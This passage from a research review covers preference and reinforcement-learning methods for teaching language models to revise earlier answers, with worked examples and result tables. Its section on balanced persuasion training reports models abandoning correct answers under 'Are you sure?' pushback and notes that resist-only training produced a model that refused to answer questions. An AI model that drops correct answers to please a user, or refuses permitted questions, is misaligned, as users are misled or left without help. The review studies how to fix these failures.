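Two additions would make the comparison more informative. One is a third model that receives further SFT on the chosen answers alone. If its compliance falls as much as the DPO model's, the contrast with rejected answers is not the cause. The other is a conversation history that neither model wrote. *Same Evidence, Different Answers* (2026) uses a simple version of this for mathematics, inserting a fabricated assistant message that claims to have solved the problem and gives a wrong number. The user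 then asks for the final answer, so a model that repeats the number has relied on text it did not produce. The same method would work with a supplied travel post.

The experiment would need far more than 80 requests. If 70% of the rewrites comply fully before DPO and 60% after it, detecting the difference with 80% probability takes about 350 requests for each model. The experiment would need about 700 requests to test whether the loss is 10 points larger on the tuned model's own answers than on the SFT model's. Both figures assume independent results, so comparing results on the same requests could reduce them. The researchers would also have to repeat the DPO stage with several random seeds.

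## Which kinds of training improve revision?

Revision improves most clearly when training examples include an earlier answer and reward the model both for improving bad answers and for keeping good ones. Adding ordinary conversations to preference data may help much less. In one experiment with school mathematics, reinforcement learning over several turns made models worse at single-turn answers and did not clearly improve their multi-turn answers. The evidence comes from related tasks, such as improving a draft or reconsidering a fact, because none of these studies tested rewrites like the Hawaii one.

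### Preference pairs that contain a revision request

The most direct remedy is to train on preference pairs whose prompts contain a conversation and a revision request. For the Hawaii item, the prompt would be the original request, the finished post and the message about the letter A. Suppose the post includes the sentences "We spent the morning at Hanauma Bay. The colours of Waimea Canyon amazed us." The chosen answer could be "At Hanauma Bay we spent the morning. Amazing colours filled Waimea Canyon." The rejected answer would change the first sentence in the same way but leave the second unchanged.

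Some preference pairs need a rejected answer that makes the requested change but loses content. For example, every sentence might begin with A, as the user asked, but the answer no longer mentions Waimea Canyon. If every rejected answer were a near-copy of the previous answer, the model could lower the loss just by changing the text, even if it dropped content.

*Optimizing Conversational Quality in Spoken Dialogue Systems with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes preference pairs for voice assistants in which the prompt contains the conversation so far and the two answers are competing replies to the user's latest turn. The scores used to choose between them cover meaning, sound and style, but not whether a reply makes a requested change.

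Real chats could supply the revision requests. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) uses follow-ups such as "Could you provide more details?" and reports that such feedback makes up about 27% of user messages in WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs. A model rewrites its original answer to address the follow-up. The rewrite then becomes the chosen answer, and the original becomes the rejected one. But the prompt seems to end before the follow-up, so the pair teaches the model to write a better first answer. To teach revision, a developer would have to include the original answer and the follow-up in the prompt.

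Even a well-built pair may not stop copying, because a near-copy starts out much more likely than a full rewrite. Suppose the reference model gives the near-copy a log-probability of −20 and the rewrite −45, and training moves them to −24 and −41. The margin is 8, the same as in the earlier worked pair, but the near-copy is still about 24 million times more likely. The rewrite becomes more likely only when the margin passes 25. SFT on good rewrites before DPO would reduce the near-copy's initial advantage. The same imbalance may help explain why DPO made models worse at using corrected conditions in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, although the DPO pairs in that paper had earlier answers in their prompts.

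The results of preference tuning also depend on which model writes the answers. *AIR* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a study of how to build preference data, tuned an eight-billion-parameter model on pairs that combined one of its own answers with one from another model. The tuned model averaged 29.4 on three benchmarks when either answer could be the chosen one, but 15.9 when the chosen answer always came from another model. It had scored 16.9 before DPO. A developer who always rejects the model's own near-copies in favour of a stronger model's rewrites would also be taking every chosen answer from another model.

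### Rewarding a model for keeping a correct answer

A model that trains only on requests for change may learn to change its answer after any follow-up. The data therefore also needs cases where the model should keep what it said. The maths item from MT-Bench, where $f(2) = 0$, shows how the same follow-up can call for either response:

| Earlier answer | Follow-up | Chosen answer | Rejected answer |
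|---|---|---|---|
| $f(2) = 0$ | "Are you sure?" | Checks the sum and keeps 0 | Apologizes and changes to 4 |
| $f(2) = 4$ | "Are you sure?" | Finds the slip and changes to 0 | Repeats 4 |

Stengel-Eskin, Hase and Bansal (2024), in *Teaching Models to Balance Resisting and Accepting Persuasion*, tested this kind of balance with trivia questions. Two small models debated each question for up to four turns, and at each turn the software generated several alternative replies. A reply scored a point if its answer was correct, plus a point for each correct answer in the replies that followed from it. Two replies to the same debate history became a preference pair if their scores and answers both differed. Some pairs reward a model for keeping a correct answer, and others for accepting a correction.

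The researchers trained some models on only one type of pair and others on an equal mixture. Half of the test conversations pushed the model from a right answer to a wrong one, and half did the reverse. The table shows Llama-3.1-70B's accuracy, averaged over three training runs.

| Training | Keeps a correct answer | Accepts a correction | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.5% | 61.5% | 58.0% |
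| Accepting only | 41.7% | 66.2% | 54.0% |
| Resisting only | 50.7% | 13.7% | 32.2% |
| Balanced | 80.4% | 68.7% | 74.6% |

Balanced training, which taught the model both to resist pushback and to accept corrections, produced the best results on both. Training only to resist nearly eliminated the model's ability to accept corrections, and training only to accept corrections improved that ability less than balanced training did.

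A small drop was again misleading in a simpler test, in which the user replied "I don't think so. Are you sure?" The untrained model's score fell from 73.1% to 40.1% after the challenge. The resist-only model's score fell by only 0.4 points, but it started low, at 43.9%, partly because some training runs produced a model that refused to answer questions. The balanced model scored 73.2% before the challenge and 73.4% after it.

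Stengel-Eskin and colleagues also examined what determined when the balanced eight-billion-parameter model switched answers. The probabilities it gave to its current answer and to the proposed alternative were enough to predict its choice 96% of the time. Comparing plausibility suits trivia, where one answer is right. It would not help with the Hawaii request, because the old post is plausible as a blog post and only the user's message makes it unsuitable. A training mixture for general use would need rewrites as well as disputed facts.

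### Turning ordinary pairs into revision training

Zeng, Cui and colleagues (2025), in *ARIES*, found a way to teach revision without collecting conversations. They took ordinary preference pairs and placed one of the two answers in the prompt as a draft, followed by a fixed instruction to improve it. Let $d$ be the draft, $z$ the instruction, and $m_d$ the usual DPO margin between the better answer $y_w$ and the worse answer $y_l$, now calculated with $x$, $d$ and $z$ in the prompt. Their revision loss is then equivalent to

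$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{refine}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \beta\, m_{y_l}\right)^2 + \left(\tfrac{1}{2} - \beta\, m_{y_w}\right)^2\right]$$

The left-hand term teaches the model to replace a worse draft with the better answer. The right-hand term teaches it to prefer repeating a draft that is already the better answer over replacing it with the worse one. Each term reaches its minimum when $\beta m_d$ is one half, which is a margin of 5 if $\beta = 0.1$, so the loss does not reward ever larger margins, unlike the DPO loss. The full method adds this loss to an ordinary DPO loss, after an SFT stage that also includes drafts to improve.

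The researchers started with the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B and used 30,000 pairs for the first round of preference training. They then compared the model's first answers on AlpacaEval 2 with its answers after three rounds of self-revision. The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with and without length correction.

| Training | Raw, first answer | Raw, revised | Corrected, first answer | Corrected, revised |
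|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 12.7 | 8.1 | 15.9 | 13.8 |
| Ordinary DPO | 16.7 | 12.6 | 17.9 | 18.3 |
| ARIES, SFT stage | 15.5 | 18.6 | 15.9 | 20.0 |
| ARIES, first preference round | 18.6 | 27.1 | 19.1 | 28.8 |
| ARIES, two more rounds with a reward model | 46.8 | 63.3 | 45.0 | 62.3 |

After the first preference round, revision raised the ARIES model's raw win rate by 8.5 points but lowered the ordinary DPO model's by 4.1 points. The ARIES gain remains after correcting for length, so longer answers do not explain it.

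Zeng and colleagues suggest that models tuned only with methods like DPO struggle to revise, but among their ordinary models, the SFT model lost slightly more from revision than the DPO model did. DPO improved both first and revised answers. On MATH, a set of competition problems, revision raised the SFT model's score from 18.2% to 29.5%, while the DPO model's score fell from 35.1% to 34.6%. DPO removed the benefit of revising there and so widened the turn drop, but its revised answers were still better than the SFT model's.

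ARIES always used a general instruction to improve the draft, so it did not test revision to a user's specification. The right-hand term of its loss also trains the model to treat repeating a good draft as something that can be correct. To train a model for requested rewrites, a developer would have to replace the general instruction with the user's request and judge both answers against it, so that the old Hawaii post would count as the worse answer however well written it was.

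### Ordinary conversations in the preference data

Multi-turn training data exposes a model to prompts that contain earlier answers, even though many of the conversations include no revision request. *AIR* compared preference pairs with single-message prompts to pairs with multi-turn prompts. The prompts came from ShareGPT, a collection of chatbot conversations, and the starting model was the SFT version of Tülu 3 8B. After DPO, the model trained on multi-turn pairs scored 0.7 higher on MT-Bench's second turn but no higher on single-turn tests.

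The size of that gain is unclear because the paper does not state its unit. GPT-4o scored MT-Bench answers from 1 to 10, and the paper's tables use that scale, but the researchers converted scores to a 100-point scale when averaging benchmarks. If the gain of 0.7 is on the 10-point scale, it is about as large as the improvement in the overall MT-Bench score from all of the paper's main recommendations combined (6.51 to 7.23). If it is on the 100-point scale, it equals only 0.07 points on the 10-point scale. The paper calls the gain "marginal", which fits the smaller figure better.

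If MT-Bench scores have the spread assumed earlier, the difference between two models' mean turn-two scores has a standard error of about 0.35. The larger reading would be about two standard errors and the smaller about a fifth of one, so whether there is a result to explain depends on which unit is correct.

He and colleagues sorted existing prompts into single-turn and multi-turn groups, so the groups may differ in topic and difficulty as well as length. *TurnWise* avoided much of this problem by comparing its added conversations with the same conversations cut to one turn. Some ShareGPT histories may also be poor training data. In one example, the user asks for summaries of marketing books, and the assistant replies twice with the same sentence about lemon juice. A model trained to answer well after such a history learns to ignore its earlier answers, which would not help it revise them.

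### Judging the next answer or the whole conversation

A judge can compare two next answers or two finished conversations. Comparing next answers works well for the Hawaii rewrite, since anyone can see whether the sentences begin with A. It works less well when an answer's value only becomes clear later. *Multi-turn Reinforcement Learning from Preference Human Feedback* (Lang, Calandriello and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a chatbot that lacks the information to answer properly. A clarifying question may look worse than a direct answer until the judge sees the user's reply.

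A simulation called Education Dialogue was used to test whole-conversation judgments. One small model plays a teacher, and another plays a student with a preferred way of learning. In one sample conversation about the periodic table, the student asks for a class discussion and the teacher refuses. In another, the teacher agrees to try it. Gemini Ultra, a Google model, judged which of two complete conversations showed better teaching.

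Their main algorithm, MTPO, gives each reply credit for what happens after it:

$$Q(h_t, y_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[P(c \succ c') - \alpha \sum_{k \ge t} \mathrm{KL}_k \;\middle|\; h_t, y_t\right]$$

Here $h_t$ is the conversation so far, $y_t$ the reply, $c$ the finished conversation and $c'$ a rival conversation. $P(c \succ c')$ is the chance that the judge prefers $c$. The KL terms, weighted by $\alpha$, keep the model close to its starting version. Because the judge compares whole conversations, a question that looks unhelpful at turn two can be rewarded for a success at turn eight.

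The baseline used judgments of individual replies, but its prompt still included the earlier conversation. The experiment therefore compares ways of judging answers, not the effect of including earlier messages. The table shows how often Gemini Ultra preferred one method's conversations to another's.

| Comparison | 770-million model | 3-billion model |
|---|---|---|
| Reply-level training preferred to SFT | 79.4% | 70.5% |
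| Conversation-level reward model preferred to reply-level training | 54.8% | 82.0% |
| MTPO variant preferred to reply-level training | 72.3% | 93–95% |

Training on preferences between whole conversations worked better than training on preferences between single replies, especially with the larger model, though reply-level training already did much better than supervised fine-tuning (SFT). The models were small even for 2024, and Gemini Ultra both supplied the training preferences and judged the results.

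Judging whole conversations could reinforce poor revisions. Suppose one conversation has a superb Hawaii post and a careless rewrite, while another has a plain post and a perfect rewrite. If the judge prefers the first conversation because of its post, training will also reinforce its careless rewrite. *Note2Chat* (2026), which trains models to take medical histories, reports a similar problem with tuning on 11,403 pairs of complete dialogues. It describes the signal as too coarse to identify particular bad turns, and then treats each turn as a separate reasoning problem.

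In *SDPO*, Kong, Ma and colleagues (2025) tried a compromise for negotiations and other social conversations. GPT-4o finds the turn where an unsuccessful conversation went wrong, and the software generates five new continuations from that point. GPT-4o then selects the part of the best continuation that made the difference, and the training compares it with an equally long part of the original. The lengths must match because each turn adds a constant similar to $Z(x)$ in the derivation of DPO, and these constants cancel only if both sides contain the same number of turns.

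When the tuned models talked to copies of themselves, they scored 7.95 out of 10 for reaching their goals after DPO on single turns, about 8.3 after training on whole conversations, and 8.56 after training on segments. With GPT-4o as the partner, the differences were smaller (7.80, about 8.0 and 8.13). Training on segments could suit revisions that take several turns, such as when a rewrite omits Waimea Canyon, the user complains, and the model restores it, but a single rewrite needs only one turn.

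Reward models also need suitable comparisons. *MUSIC* (2025) reports that common preference datasets mostly contain single messages or conversations that differ only in the final turn, and it creates pairs that differ over several turns. These pairs help a reward model judge consistency across a conversation, but to teach a single rewrite, a developer needs pairs that differ only in the final turn.

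### When multi-turn training did not help

Liu, Song and colleagues (2025) reported a negative result with reinforcement learning in *Multi-turn Training with Basic Human Feedback Helps Little on LLM Reasoning*. They trained Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct for five passes through GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and compared single-turn with multi-turn training. In the multi-turn training, as in the "Try Again" study, an automatic message followed each wrong answer and asked for another attempt.

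They tried three ways of rewarding the multi-turn conversations:

- a reward of 1 for eventually reaching the right answer, with training on every response in the conversation;
- the same reward, with training on the last response only;
- training on every response, with a reward of $1/\log_2(t+1)$ for a correct answer at turn $t$, which gives 1 for the first attempt, 0.63 for the second and 0.5 for the third.

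Each model then took two tests, one allowing up to eight turns with feedback and the other eight independent attempts. On the eight-turn test, multi-turn training had no clear advantage over single-turn training under any of the rewards. On independent attempts, models with multi-turn training did clearly worse, except with the declining reward, where the gap was small.

The flat reward probably explains much of the damage. Success at the eighth turn receives the same reward as immediate success, so training does little to encourage a correct first answer. When the model trains on every response, a late success even reinforces the wrong answers that came before it. The declining reward restores some of the incentive to answer correctly at once.

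Liu and colleagues set the sampling temperature to zero in their tests, which complicates the comparison because a model then normally gives the same answer each time. If that setting applied to the independent attempts, all eight would be nearly identical and the test would mostly measure accuracy on one attempt. The models with multi-turn training would then have gained more from feedback than the others, but only by making up for worse first answers.

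This result seems to contradict the "Try Again" study, where multi-turn training helped. Liu and colleagues point to unequal tests in earlier work, but the "Try Again" models kept their advantage when every model had the same number of turns. The "Try Again" reward also differed in that it penalized repeated answers and fell faster with each attempt. GSM8K may also have been too easy to show a gain, since a model of this size can probably solve most of it within eight turns.

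The more important difference is how much new information the later turns contain. Liu and colleagues distinguish tasks whose first message contains everything the model needs from tasks where essential information arrives later. On GSM8K, "your answer is wrong" rules out one answer, and the model can ignore its old working and start again. The later turns mattered more in *Breaking Contextual Inertia*, where users corrected the conditions of a problem, and ordinary reinforcement learning on conversations did help. The Hawaii rewrite is closer to that case, because the first message does not mention the letter A and the model needs the old post to know what to keep. The negative result is therefore only weak evidence that multi-turn training won't improve rewrites, though it is a good reason to check first answers after such training.

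### Remedies compared

The table includes the methods from earlier sections. "Revision measured" means the researchers tested whether the model changed or kept its earlier answer appropriately, or whether its revised answers were better.

| Remedy | Data needed | What improved | Cost | Revision measured? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drafts in the prompt (Zeng and colleagues) | Ordinary preference pairs | Quality after self-revision | Extra SFT and loss terms | Yes, for general requests to improve |
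| Balanced persuasion (Stengel-Eskin and colleagues) | Debates on questions with known answers | Keeping correct answers and accepting corrections | Generating and scoring many debates | Yes, for facts |
| Multi-turn prompts (*AIR*) | Existing conversations | MT-Bench turn two, by an unclear amount | No gain on single-turn tests | No |
| Synthetic conversations (*TurnWise*) | Generated conversations with answer pairs | Answers in conversation | Generating the data; other abilities barely changed | No |
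| Whole-conversation judgments (Lang and colleagues) | A simulated user and pairs of conversations | Simulated teaching | Running full conversations during training | No |
| Segment pairs (Kong and colleagues) | Failed conversations and new continuations | Reaching social goals | A strong model to find errors | No |
| "Try again" reinforcement learning | Problems with checkable answers | Problems solved within five attempts | Lower accuracy for one model on HotpotQA | Yes, for repeated attempts |
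| Basic feedback (Liu and colleagues) | Problems with checkable answers | No clear gain | Worse single-turn accuracy | Yes, for repeated attempts |
| Reinforcement learning with single-turn anchors | Conversations with a complete one-message version | Use of added and corrected conditions | Unsuitable when the old answer must be kept | Yes, for corrected conditions |
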